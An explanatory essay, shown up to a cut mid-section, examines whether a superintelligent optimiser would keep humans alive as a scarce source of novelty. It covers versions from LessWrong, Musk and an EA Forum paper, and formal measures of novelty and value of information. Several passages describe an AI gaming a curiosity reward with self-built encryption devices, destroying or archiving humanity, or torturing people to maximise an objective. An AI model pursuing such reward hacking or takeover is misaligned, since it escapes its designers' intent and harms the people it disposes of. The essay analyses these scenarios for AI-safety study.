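# Humans as a scarce source of novelty, and whether an optimiser would preserve them for it

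## The argument, its history and its premises

Writers on artificial intelligence have long asked whether machines far more capable than people would have any reason to keep people alive. One answer is that doing so would serve the machines' own interests. Humans keep producing new things, hardly anything else in the known universe does, and a machine that destroyed them would lose a supply it could not easily replace. This argument matters most for an AI that does not value human lives in themselves, because one that did would already have a reason to preserve them.

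### Basic terms

An optimiser is an agent that chooses actions to maximise some measure, called its objective. The standard example, made famous by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose objective is the number of paperclips in existence. Writers usually imagine it as a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans in almost every domain. Greater intelligence would not by itself give it a better objective. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) summarises Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI can combine any level of intelligence with any goal, including goals that humans would think worthless.

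Paperclips have terminal value for this machine, which means that it values them for their own sake. Steel, electricity and a good theory of metallurgy have only instrumental value, as means to more paperclips. Humans have no terminal value for it, and their instrumental value could be positive or negative. They might repair its factories, but they might also switch it off, and their bodies and farmland contain material that it could turn into wire.

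The reference article *Instrumental convergence* defines the term as the observation that widely different goals can lead to very similar strategies. The usual examples are staying in existence and acquiring resources, and they usually count against preserving humans, who stand in the way of both. The novelty argument is an attempt to use the same reasoning in favour of preserving humans, on the premises that access to new information is also useful for almost any goal and that humans are the main source of it.

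### The five premises

The writers who make the argument seldom set it out in full. A complete version needs five premises:

1. The optimiser wants new outcomes, or the information they carry.
2. Humans produce such outcomes in quantity.
3. Few other things do.
4. Replacing humans as a source would cost the optimiser more than keeping them.
5. The costs and risks of keeping humans are smaller than the gain from what they produce.

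Conclusion: the optimiser will preserve humans.

A little algebra shows how the last two premises combine. Let B be the benefit that the optimiser draws from human novelty, K what it loses by keeping humans (including the risk they pose and the other uses of what they consume), and S what it loses by getting the same benefit from a substitute. Keeping humans yields B − K, replacing them yields B − S, and doing without the novelty yields nothing. Keeping them is the best choice only if K is smaller than both B and S. Suppose B is 100 and K is 10. The optimiser gains 90 by keeping humans, and would keep them if it had no substitute. If somebody then finds a substitute for which S is 4, the optimiser gains 96 by switching, although humans are as productive as before and keeping them would still yield 90.

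Scarcity bears on this through S, since a thing with few other sources tends to take a lot of resources to replace. But a scarce thing can become easy to replace. Ice was scarce in hot countries until refrigerators made it cheap. Evidence that nothing else produces novelty today therefore supports premise 3 directly, but it supports the premise about the resources needed for replacement only if nobody, including the optimiser, can build a new source.

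The conclusion also leaves open how many humans the optimiser would keep and in what condition; a farmer preserves a herd.

### From "They Will Need Us" to the generative ethic

In 2012 Kaj Sotala asked readers of LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, for arguments that destroying humans would mean losing "something essentially irreplaceable". He was preparing material for the survey he later published with Yampolskiy, and had very little to put in a planned category called "They Will Need Us". One entry was Samuel Butler's 1863 suggestion that machines would need people to help them reproduce. Another came from the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who had used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that human minds can do something no machine can.

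Readers suggested a few more reasons for AI to keep humans. One repeated the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's idea that machines should keep people as a backup, because if every machine vanished, people would eventually build advanced machines again. Another expected superintelligences to study their own origins closely to help them guess what kinds of aliens they might meet. A third mentioned the belief that machines cannot be truly creative, but said people usually use it to argue that human-level AI is impossible, rather than as a reason for AI to keep humans.

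These are different needs, and most of them do not last. The need Butler describes ends once machines can build machines. Vinge's backup requires a surviving human population, but not any novelty from it. Studying the past is closer to the novelty argument because it values humans as a source of information, though good records might serve as well as living people. In the published survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy sort the "do nothing" responses under three headings (AI is too distant to matter, the risk is small, human extinction would be acceptable), and "They Will Need Us" is not one of them.

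*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, posted on LessWrong in about July 2023, gives a fuller version. Its author is apparently a user named Macro Flaneur, who tagged it "instrumental convergence" at around that time, according to the Alignment Forum's log of tagged posts. The post is openly speculative and opens with a request for criticism. It starts from the idea that learning is compression. A mind that finds a pattern in its data can store the pattern instead of the data, and can predict better as a result. Better prediction helps with any objective, so the post argues that every superintelligence will look for new patterns. On this view, it cannot find them by running simulations, because a simulation only works out the consequences of what the machine already knows, as when a chess program plays against itself. New patterns have to come from the outside world, which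 is mostly empty space and gas. The largest known concentration of complexity there, on this account, is human civilisation together with the rest of life on Earth.

The post applies this to the paperclip maximiser. As it spreads through space, it might meet a rival that maximises screwdrivers, and some pattern in human affairs might help the paperclip maximiser win. Destroying humanity would destroy training data. Meddling would spoil the data too, so the machine would first make itself secure and then watch Earth without interfering. As evidence, the post cites the way governments shield the isolated peoples of the Nicobar Islands from contact and engineers sterilise probes bound for Mars.

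That evidence is weak, because the people who do these things have moral and scientific motives that a paperclip maximiser need not share. The screwdriver story also has a gap. The author reasons that some useful pattern may remain to be found, however small the chance, but this shows only that the benefit B is above zero. Premise 5 requires B to be above K, and the post gives no estimate of either.

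### Musk's version, then and now

The best-known version of the argument is Elon Musk's. In April 2023 he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to annihilate humans, because they are an interesting part of it. When he introduced his company xAI in July 2023, Musk said that its purpose was to understand the universe and that the safest AI would be "maximally curious". He added that to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*, reported the talk and noted an awkward precedent in fiction, a short story in which a computer spares five people in order to torture them.

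Musk differs from the LessWrong author on premise 1. He proposes to build an optimiser that wants novelty, rather than expecting every optimiser to want it, so the objection that curiosity is not universal does not apply to his version. In principle, he could use a formal theory of curiosity, such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's, to design it. But Musk's argument covers only AI systems that their makers have successfully designed to want novelty.

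He was still making the argument in 2026. The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity* describes a clip, then circulating on X, in which he says his "intuition" is that a maximally curious AI would be safe. The most detailed statement came in February, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Musk said that Mars is boring because it is mostly rocks, and that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops. He added that eliminating humanity would free enough material for only a very small number of extra robots or solar cells, while the AI would lose the information associated with humanity. He cautioned that these were probabilities and that an AI might not adhere to its mission. He also said that humans would not control something vastly more intelligent than themselves.

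In the same interview Musk said he would tell Grok, xAI's model, to care about expanding human consciousness. This is a separate proposal, because an AI that cared about human consciousness for its own sake would preserve humans whether or not they surprised it. His remarks on scarcity also mix two kinds of scarcity. At Davos in January 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, he said that life and consciousness should be assumed to be extremely rare and "might only be us". If so, humans are a rare source of consciousness among natural objects, but it does not follow that they are a rare source of new information once machines exist.

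His more recent remarks rely less on the argument. *Elon Musk*, an account of another interview in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, notes that he did not withdraw his earlier estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, and that he would probably not press a stop button if one existed. Musk had long worried that humanity might turn out to be a bootloader for digital superintelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the operating system. In October 2026, International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* reported that he now suggested this could count as success if superintelligence then spread beyond Earth, though he kept his concerns about safety. But a bootloader's work is over once the main system runs, so the comparison gives a superintelligence no continuing use for people.

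### A version with a moral clause

A position paper posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 presents a different version of the argument, which it calls a generative ethic. The paper denies that intelligence alone leads to good values and asks developers to build two values into the systems they train. The first is generativity, the expansion of what is possible. For a system with this value, humans are the main source of outcomes it could not have derived from its own model of the world, and removing them would permanently close off possibilities.

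The paper adds a second value, dignity, because it argues that a system that values people by their output can discard them when the output falls. Dignity prohibits the system from controlling people into predictability, deceiving them, or treating them as disposable. Both values draw on the claim that an extinct or homogenised population can never be restored to correct a mistake.

The paper argues that conscious beings are irreplaceable because each is unique, with a particular history and body that no other process shares. This uniqueness doesn't establish premise 4, which requires that the *kind* of benefit they provide be hard to obtain elsewhere. Every storm is also unique, but an optimiser could do without a given storm if it could learn as much from the next one. The author also acknowledges that instilling a value in training does not guarantee that the trained system will pursue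 it.

The three versions lean on the five premises in different ways.

| Premise | Complexity post (2023) | Musk (2023–2026) | Generative ethic (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The optimiser wants novelty | Follows from any objective | Makers must build it in | Developers must plant it |
| 2. Humans produce it | Civilisation is rich in patterns | Humanity is interesting to watch | Each person is a unique source |
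| 3. Few other things do | Space is mostly empty; simulations teach nothing new | Planets and asteroids are dull | Humans and other unpredictable agents are the main source |
| 4. Replacement costs more | Assumes it | Extra robots would be copies of each other | Loss is permanent |
| 5. Keeping costs less than the gain | Holds once humans pose no threat | Eliminating humans frees very little | Prohibitions rule out the calculation |

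### Why this is not the argument from trade

A related argument is that AIs would gain more by trading with humans than by harming them. It relies on the economic principle of comparative advantage, under which two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write ten programs or ten reports in an hour, while a person can write one report or a tenth of a program. The AI gives up one program for each report it writes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a program. If the AI gives the person half a program per report, it gives up half of what it would by writing the report itself, and the person gets five times what they could have programmed in that hour.

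Nothing in this example makes the person irreplaceable, which is why Sotala set the trade argument aside in his 2012 request. Sotala and Yampolskiy object that the argument presumes the AIs lack the will or the opportunity to eliminate humans and trade with a better partner instead. If the land and energy that support the person could run a machine that writes five reports an hour, the AI does better by eliminating the person. They illustrate this with the British working horse, an example from the economist Gregory Clark. The number of working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924, as the internal combustion engine took over their work. There was always some wage at which every horse could have stayed employed, but eventually that wage was too low to pay for the horse's feed.

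The novelty argument can answer this objection if premise 4 is true, because then no better trading partner is available for the same resources. Without premise 4, it is an ordinary trade argument with surprise as the traded good, and humans are in the same position as the horses.

### The main response

Critics reply that artificial systems could supply the novelty, or that an optimiser could build some other source of it. Patel asked Musk whether humans, who may be more interesting than rocks, are also more interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that many copies of the same robot would add little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, asked why an AI that wanted variety would not simply make its robots different from one another. A commenter on the 2023 LessWrong post had already suggested engineered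 organisms or a purpose-built chaotic mechanism. This reply seems decisive against the comparison with rocks, since an optimiser would compare humans with the best thing it could make from the same resources. It is less effective against Musk's point that humans would take few resources to keep. Patel himself allowed that an AI might make a million varieties of robot and leave the humans on Earth. If keeping humans takes almost no resources, they need to add only a little novelty that the robots do not. This version of the argument does not require humans to be a major source of novelty, but it does require the optimiser to keep judging that their upkeep takes very few resources.

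## How novelty is defined and measured

How much novelty humans add, and whether robots could add the same, depends on what counts as new. An event brings new information if an observer learns something from it that they could not have predicted, and it brings a new change if it alters what happens next. Events often bring much of one and little of the other. If a mathematician proves a theorem, tells nobody and burns the notes, the proof would have been news to anyone who read it, but it changes little. When a general tosses a coin to choose between two battle plans, the result may change a great deal even though it carries very little information. A "novel change" is an outcome that an observer's model did not predict and that alters what happens next.

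Five measures of novelty bear on the argument, and three imaginary sources make them easier to compare. Each source sends an observer 1,000 binary digits, or bits. The first sends only zeros, as the observer expects. The second sends the results of fair coin flips. The third follows a 50-bit rule that the observer does not know, so its sequence looks just like coin flips until the observer finds the rule.

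### Shannon surprise

The oldest measure comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. If an observer gives an outcome probability p, the surprise of that outcome in bits is

−log₂ p

A certain outcome has zero surprise, a fair coin flip has one bit, and an outcome with a 1 in 1,024 chance has 10 bits. The zeros therefore carry no surprise for an observer that was sure of them, and the coin flips carry 1,000 bits. The third source also carries 1,000 bits for an observer that does not know the rule, because it can only guess each bit at even odds.

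Defining novelty as unpredictability weakens the case for preserving humans. Writers who call humanity interesting often seem to mean that people are hard to predict, but a coin is harder to predict, bit for bit, because grammar and habits make much of what people do easy to guess. An optimiser that wanted only surprise could get it from a coin or from radio static. In the algebra given earlier, S (what the optimiser loses by using a substitute) would be close to zero, and replacing humans would be the better choice unless keeping them took even fewer resources than flipping coins. Some unpredictability may still be necessary, since an observer can't learn anything from a source it already predicts perfectly, but it is not enough by itself.

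### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov complexity does without probabilities. The complexity of an object x is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Here U is a fixed general-purpose computer and U(p) is what it prints when it runs the program p. A very short loop can print the zeros. A program for the third sequence needs the 50-bit rule and a few bits of overhead. The coin flips almost certainly need a program about as long as the sequence. There are 2^1000 sequences of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one sequence in a thousand can be printed by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the sequence.

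Unlike surprise, this measure separates the coin from the hidden rule, but it ranks the coin highest. *Organized Complexity* (2016) calls it an error to think that Kolmogorov complexity measures the value of information, and gives coin tosses as the example. If a program needs a random string, any random string would work equally well. Noise is therefore the easiest kind of information to replace, whereas premise 4 requires human novelty to be hard to replace.

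The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs a complete description of it. That program would be enormously long for a living person, but also for the same mass of warm water, mostly because it would have to specify the positions of molecules. A high Kolmogorov complexity therefore does not distinguish humans from other matter. An optimiser also cannot calculate it in general, because no algorithm finds the shortest program for any given data.

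### Logical depth

The physicist Charles H. Bennett proposed logical depth to capture how much work it takes to produce an object from a concise description. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) reproduces the successive definitions that he tried. The first was the running time of the shortest program. A program only slightly longer might run far faster, however, so he added an allowance, called the significance level. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, work with this version:

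D(x) = min { time(p) : U(p) = x and length(p) − K(p) ≤ b }

The depth of x is the running time of the fastest program that produces it, counting only programs that cannot be shortened by more than b bits.

A deep string has a short description but takes a long time to compute from it. An example is a long list of answers to logic puzzles, where a short program can generate the puzzles but has to solve each one. The zeros are shallow because a short loop prints them quickly. The coin flips are shallow because a program that contains the whole sequence and prints it is nearly impossible to shorten and finishes almost at once. The third source could be deep or shallow, depending on how long its 50-bit rule takes to run.

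Depth fits the intuition behind the novelty argument better than either of the earlier measures. A lecture from the online course site Complexity Explorer describes complex objects as "containing internal evidence of a nontrivial causal history" and notes that researchers have considered depth a suitable measure for living beings. *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015) describes a practical proxy for depth, the time a computer takes to decompress a file.

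Bennett also proved a slow growth law, which seems to support premise 4. As the blog post *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) states it, a fast deterministic process cannot turn shallow objects into deep ones, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. Bennett (1994) gives the example of a bottle of sterile nutrient. Bacteria dropped into it will multiply, but the nutrient will not turn into bacteria by itself, although complexity did grow over geological time as life began. If human genomes, languages and institutions are deep, an optimiser that destroyed every trace of them could not quickly make anything as deep from raw materials.

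This support has two limits. First, the law applies to a process that starts from shallow objects, but an optimiser on Earth would start with genomes, libraries and living people, and could quickly copy any deep objects among them. Second, speed here is counted in computing steps rather than years, so a machine that computes a million times faster than natural processes could reach the same depth in a millionth of the time.

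The measure is also sensitive to the allowance b. Antunes and colleagues prove that for some sequences of strings, raising b by a single bit reduces the depth from a quantity that grows faster than any computable function to one that a computer can calculate. Measuring humanity's depth therefore requires choosing b first, and the choice could change the result enormously.

### Compression progress

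The measures so far give a score to an outcome or an object. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber scores the change in an observer instead. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, imagines an agent that stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Whenever the agent finds one, it receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved:

reward = C(old, history) − C(new, history)

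C is the number of bits a compressor needs to encode the history. The agent must test the old and new compressors on the same data, since otherwise a stretch of data that is easy to compress would look like progress.

The results for the three sources are as follows.

| Source | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Compression progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
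| Coin flips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Hidden rule | 1,000 | about 50 | about 950 |

Only the third source yields any progress. The observer begins by storing the sequence bit by bit, finds the rule, and can then store the 50-bit rule instead of the data. The first two sources match examples in Schmidhuber's paper of an agent that always sits in the dark and an agent in front of a screen of white noise. He calls both data streams boring because neither can be compressed further. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he uses a video of falling apples as an example of the third kind. Somebody who understands how things fall can roughly predict the third frame from the first two, and no longer needs to store every pixel.

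Schmidhuber adopted this measure after an earlier one failed. In 1990 he rewarded artificial agents for prediction errors, assuming that a large error meant there was something to learn. By 1991 he had realised that such an agent will seek out noise, where its errors always stay high. An AI built to seek surprise, in the hope that it will value people, could therefore end up valuing noise instead.

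Compression progress therefore measures learnable novelty, meaning novelty with a pattern that the observer can learn. On this measure, humans are valuable for whatever patterns the optimiser has not yet found in them, such as an undeciphered language or a new kind of mathematics. That value runs out once the optimiser has learned the patterns, just as the next 1,000 bits from the third source are worth no more than the zeros were to an observer that knows the rule. To remain a source of progress, humans would have to keep producing kinds of patterns that were new to the optimiser.

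### Novelty and learnability together

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to define a source that does not run out. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended for an observer if the sequence of things it produces, which they call artifacts, is both novel and learnable. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error that the observer makes in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t artifacts, and E for its expected value. The two conditions are:

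- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The first condition means that if the observer stops learning today, it will always find something further ahead that is harder to predict. The second means that seeing more of the past always makes any given future artifact easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues admit that the second condition is strict, and suggest a weaker version in which the prediction error is unlikely to rise.

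They test the definition on a television that shows random noise. Once an observer has learned the overall distribution of the noise, nothing new remains, so the television fails on novelty. They then add a remote control that keeps switching to an arbitrary new distribution. Each switch may be novel, but the observer can't use earlier channels to predict the next one, so the television fails on learnability.

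None of the three imaginary sources is open-ended either. Even the hidden rule stops being novel once the observer has found it. A source that switched to an unrelated 50-bit rule after every 1,000 bits would score higher on Schmidhuber's measure, since each block would yield another 950 bits of progress. But if the observer treated each block as one artifact, the source would still fail the second condition, like the television with the remote control, because the definition requires later discoveries to build on earlier ones.

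Human science seems to fit the definition. Hughes and colleagues describe a student who knows Newtonian mechanics and finds Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and current particle physics harder still. Reading the earlier work helps the student predict the later work. However, the example covers only a human student learning human science.

What counts as interesting depends on the observer's choice of error measure, because the definition has no separate term for it. The error measure determines which features of an artifact the observer tries to predict. A paperclip maximiser could find human poetry unpredictable and learnable and still count none of it, if its error measure covered only features that affect the supply of steel.

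### New to whom?

Shannon surprise depends on the probabilities an observer assigns. Compression progress depends on what the observer has already learned, and open-endedness depends on the observer's model, memory and error measure. For example, the observer in the table began with no idea of the rule behind the third source and saved 950 of its 1,000 bits. Suppose a second observer already has a list of all 2^50 rules of that length, considers them equally likely, and can check them all. The whole sequence holds only 50 bits of surprise for this observer, just enough to pick out one rule from the list. Its code for the data is already about as short as it can be, so its compression progress is about 0. A third observer that already knows the rule learns nothing, so its progress is 0.

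Hughes and colleagues use a system that designs aircraft to show that novelty depends on the observer. A mouse would find the designs novel but could not learn from them. A student of aerospace engineering would find them novel and could learn from them. A superintelligent alien would understand them easily but may find nothing new in them. Their other example is AlphaZero, a program that improved at the board game Go by playing against itself. An oracle that already knew perfect play, and judged each version of the program by how often it beat the oracle, would never find any version novel, though human experts did. A superintelligence might likewise find nothing novel in human ideas.

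However, greater ability does not always reduce novelty. An average Go player eventually stops learning from AlphaZero because its style is too strange, while an expert can keep learning. Hughes and colleagues also note that a superhuman system might have fewer memory limits than people, and so might keep finding a source open-ended after people had stopped. A superintelligence may already know most of what surprises us, but it may also find patterns in human behaviour that look like noise to us. None of the definitions settles which effect is larger, because that depends on the superintelligence. They also don't specify how long novelty must last. A system can be open-ended for a limited period, and an optimiser that kept humans only for their novelty would have little reason to keep them after that period ended.

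Kolmogorov complexity and logical depth, in their idealised forms, are exceptions because they depend on the object and a choice of reference computer but not on what anybody knows. This makes them more objective but less useful for predicting what an optimiser would want, because an optimiser always starts with some knowledge. Researchers can account for that knowledge by measuring an object relative to it. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) defines the depth of one string relative to another as the time the shortest program needs to compute the first from the second, and *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) also lets a program use auxiliary information. If that information is everything a superintelligence knows, both measures depend on the observer.

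Hughes and colleagues leave open whether all reasonable observers would eventually agree about which systems are open-ended. They might agree if they all came to predict in roughly the same way as Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every computable explanation and gives more weight to simpler ones. Eventual agreement would be little help to humans if a superintelligence learned to predict this way before they did.

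### Information and change

All five measures deal with information in some form. Surprise, compression progress and open-endedness concern what an observer gains or could gain, and Kolmogorov complexity concerns what an object contains. Logical depth comes closest to measuring change, since it reflects how much computation must have gone into an object, but it covers only the object's past. Measuring change in the sense used here requires comparing what happens after an event with what would have happened without it, which none of the five does.

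An optimiser that wants information from humans might need only a good record of what they did, while one that wants change needs something that goes on acting. Unforeseen change may work against an optimiser that wants neither for its own sake. For example, a strike at the wire factory is a novel change, but a paperclip maximiser would count it under K, the losses from keeping humans, and not under B, the benefit.

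### Logical depth as an AI's objective

One proposal tried to use depth to protect human history directly. The LessWrong post *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence* asks what people should program an all-powerful machine, which it calls a supercontroller, to maximise if they want human history to continue. Its author's answer was to favour futures that make use of the computation humanity has already done. After commenters had criticised the first formula and the author had found further mistakes in it, a second post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, proposed a new one:

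g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h)

Here u describes a future state of the universe, and h describes humanity as it is when someone sets the objective. D(u/h) is the depth of u relative to h, meaning the time a computer that already has h needs to compute u. The score is therefore the computing time saved by having h. The post models change in the universe as computation, so a future that continues human processes should be quicker to compute from h than from scratch.

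Some invented numbers show the intended effect. Suppose h has a depth of 1,000. In one future, human culture keeps developing and reaches a depth of 5,000, of which 4,000 remain to be computed from h, so g is 1,000. In another, self-copying machines spread through the galaxy and overwrite every trace of people. That future also has a depth of 5,000, but h doesn't help compute it, so g is 0 and the supercontroller would choose the first future.

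Commenters on the first post doubted that the choice would be so benign. One pointed out that a machine could obtain deep computation by making people carry out the steps of a calculation, as parts of a giant computer. Another suggested that people might produce more depth when in pain, because pain makes them think frantically, and that the machine would then torture them. The author replied to the first objection that a factory of people solving generic puzzles would score badly, because its depth would not come from anything particular to humanity, and that a world in which everybody made art about the human condition would score better. The commenter saw no reason why the two should differ in depth at the level of physics.

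The author's reply deals with generic puzzles, since h would not shorten the work of solving them, but it fails against a calculation that needs h as its input. A commenter on the second post suggested that the machine would repeatedly put h, the description of humanity, through a scrambling function, as security software does with passwords to make them slow to crack. The output would depend on h at every step but use nothing that people value in it. Others expected the machine to keep people drugged in pods or in stasis while it worked on something else. The author accepted that one version of the objection, in which the machine freezes humanity and covers the universe with intricate fractal machinery, needed more mathematics.

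The author claimed only that the objective would keep humanity in existence, but even that looks doubtful on the author's own reasoning. In a comment on the first post, the author gave a rough rule that knowing a deep string w reduces another string's depth by less than the depth of w. If so, g can never exceed the depth of h, which is 1,000 in the example. The future with a flourishing culture scores about 1,000, but so does a universe that contains an intact archive of humanity and nothing else of any depth, because the archive has a depth of about 1,000 and takes almost no time to compute from h. Another commenter had already asked what would stop the machines from scanning everybody's brain, storing the data in a secure vault and killing the people.

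## When an optimiser has a reason to want new outcomes

New information can be valuable as a means to something else (instrumental value) or for its own sake (terminal value). *maximal curiousity is not useful*, a LessWrong post about Musk's plan, illustrates terminal value with a child who learns about dinosaurs only because they love them. An optimiser would resemble the child if its objective rewarded novelty itself, and premise 1 (the optimiser wants new outcomes, or the information they carry) would hold by design. For an optimiser with some other fixed objective, such as making paperclips, premise 1 holds only when something new would help it achieve that objective.

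### An objective that rewards novelty itself

Schmidhuber once recommended such an objective. According to the Alignment Forum entry *unforeseen maximum*, he told the 2009 Singularity Summit that the best and most moral objective for an AI was compression progress, the bits it saves by finding shorter encodings. He expected an AI with this objective to do science and make art. In the question period, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that it would instead build devices that encrypt very regular streams of ones and zeros with random keys and then reveal the keys to the AI.

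For example, suppose a device encrypts a million zeros with a 256-bit key. Without the key, the AI cannot tell the result from noise and has to store all million bits. Once the device reveals the key, the AI can store the key and a short program instead, which saves almost a million bits. The device then picks a new key and starts again. An ordinary computer can encrypt a million bits in well under a second, and no human scientist could supply compressible discoveries at that rate. The AI would get an excellent score while learning nothing that a person would call interesting.

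Designers could refuse to count this kind of progress. Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness would exclude it, because knowing one random key does not help an observer predict the next stream. But *Unforeseen maximum* warns that when designers penalise one unwanted solution, the next-best solution is often very similar. The problem may also not appear during development, while the AI is still too weak to build the devices.

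In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander raises a different difficulty, which is that developers train an AI by rewarding behaviour that looks curious, and many different goals produce that behaviour. An AI that explores lost Mayan cities and the icy moons of Neptune might have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could satisfy that goal by destroying the solar system, leaving nothing to find out. An optimiser that wants to go on learning has some reason to keep hard-to-predict things around, but one that wants no gaps in its knowledge gains by destroying them.

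Alexander also doubts that a curious AI would be interested in the parts of human life that people care about. It might find fingerprint formation more complex than all of human cooking. After studying people for a thousand years, it might prefer to replace them with intelligent lizards.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the general form of this objection on the companion website to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they argue that even an AI that sought interesting things and found humans interesting would have more interesting uses for the same matter and energy, such as building other minds and studying those. They make the same point about Musk's proposal for a truth-seeking AI in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, arguing that happy, healthy, free humans are not an efficient means of producing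 truths.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer a calculation, but their claim is hard to dispute for an optimiser that wants as much novelty as possible from every kilogram of matter. It would keep humans only if they produced more novelty than any other arrangement of that matter it could think of. The claim is weaker for an optimiser that values each further example of a kind less, and so wants a broad collection. Humans could be included in that collection without being the best item in it, although a small sample of them might be enough.

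### What information is worth to a fixed objective

An optimiser with a fixed objective can put a number on what it would gain from new information. Decision theorists define the value of information as the expected improvement in an agent's result from learning something before it acts:

VOI = E_s[ max_a E(U | a, s) ] − max_a E(U | a)

U is the score on the objective, a is an action and s is a signal that the agent might receive. The first term is the expected score of the best action after the signal, averaged over all the signals that might arrive. The second is the expected score of the best action without a signal.

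Suppose a paperclip maximiser can open one of two mines. Mine A will certainly yield 100 tonnes of iron. Mine B is equally likely to yield 180 tonnes or nothing, for an average of 90, so without more information the maximiser opens A. It could first survey B. The result is either "rich" or "empty", and is correct some percentage of the time.

| Accuracy of the survey | Best action after "rich" | Best action after "empty" | Average result | Value of the survey |
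|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Open B: 180 | Open A: 100 | 140 | 40 |
| 80% | Open B: 144 | Open A: 100 | 122 | 22 |
| 55% | Open A: 100 | Open A: 100 | 100 | 0 |

The survey in the last row carries information, because an answer of "rich" raises the chance that B is rich from 50% to 55%. But B would then yield 99 tonnes on average, so the maximiser would still open A. Information is worth nothing to an agent if no possible result would change what the agent does. It is worth acquiring only when its value exceeds that of what the agent gives up to get it.

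Having some chance of changing an optimiser's decision is a much harder test for a pattern than being new or learnable. Next year's popular music may surprise a paperclip maximiser and teach it a good deal about rhythm, but the songs are worth nothing to it if none could change how it makes paperclips. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* claims that every superintelligence will want new patterns, but this holds only for patterns that pass the test.

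An optimiser would often be unable to tell in advance which patterns are worth investigating. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares consider someone who digs up an odd-looking patch of dirt out of curiosity and finds treasure, although no calculation about that patch would have justified digging. They reply that an agent can calculate from similar past cases. It might decide always to investigate a strange squawking noise in the bathroom, and to investigate discoloured ground only when digging takes little effort.

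This answer supports the novelty argument a little, because a paperclip maximiser could have a reason to study people without knowing what it would find. However, the agent they describe sets a budget for investigating unexplained things in general, and human affairs would compete for it with everything else the agent does not yet understand.

### The paperclip maximiser and its rival

The complexity post's example of a pattern that could matter to a paperclip maximiser is one that helps it defeat a screwdriver maximiser. The post puts no figures on this contest, so the following ones are only an illustration. Suppose the chance of a decisive contest is 10%, the winner takes everything, and studying humans raises the maximiser's chance of winning from 50.0% to 50.1%. The gain is

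0.10 × (0.501 − 0.500) = 0.0001

or one ten-thousandth of everything at stake. The result depends heavily on the guesses. With a 1% chance of a contest it falls to 0.00001. If a contest is certain and studying humans adds a full percentage point, it rises to 0.01, a thousand times as much.

One ten-thousandth may still be a lot. If a galaxy of 100 billion stars is at stake, one ten-thousandth is worth ten million stars, and humans live beside only one. This is the best case for the argument, because even a tiny improvement in the odds seems to justify leaving the Earth alone.

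But a large stake makes every small difference in the odds important, including those that count against keeping humans. If humans, left alone, had a one in 10,000 chance of stopping the maximiser before it spread, the expected loss would be about one ten-thousandth of everything at stake, which cancels the gain. The maximiser would also consider other uses for the Earth. If turning the planet into a computer for planning wars raised its chance of winning by 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.1, the gain would be twice as large.

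The calculation also attributes the whole improvement from 50.0% to 50.1% to living humans. If the maximiser could get nine tenths of that improvement from what people have already written down, keeping them alive would add only 0.01 percentage points, and the gain would be 0.00001.

### When exploration should stop

The value of studying something usually falls as an agent learns more about it. Statisticians analyse this with bandit problems, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. In these problems, an agent faces several levers that pay different, unknown amounts. Each pull earns a reward and reveals something about the lever, so the agent has to divide its pulls between exploring levers it knows little about and exploiting the best one it has found.

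In the 1970s the British statistician John Gittins found an exact solution for an important class of these problems. The agent gives each lever a score, now known as the Gittins index, and always pulls the lever with the highest score. If the agent could take a fixed payment each turn instead of pulling a lever, a lever's index would be the payment that made it equally willing to take the payment for ever or to try the lever with the option of switching to the payment later.

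Take a lever that either always pays 1 or never pays anything, so that a single pull settles which. Let p be the chance that it pays, and let γ be the agent's discount factor, the fraction of a reward's value that remains if it arrives one pull later. Then

index = p / (1 − γ(1 − p))

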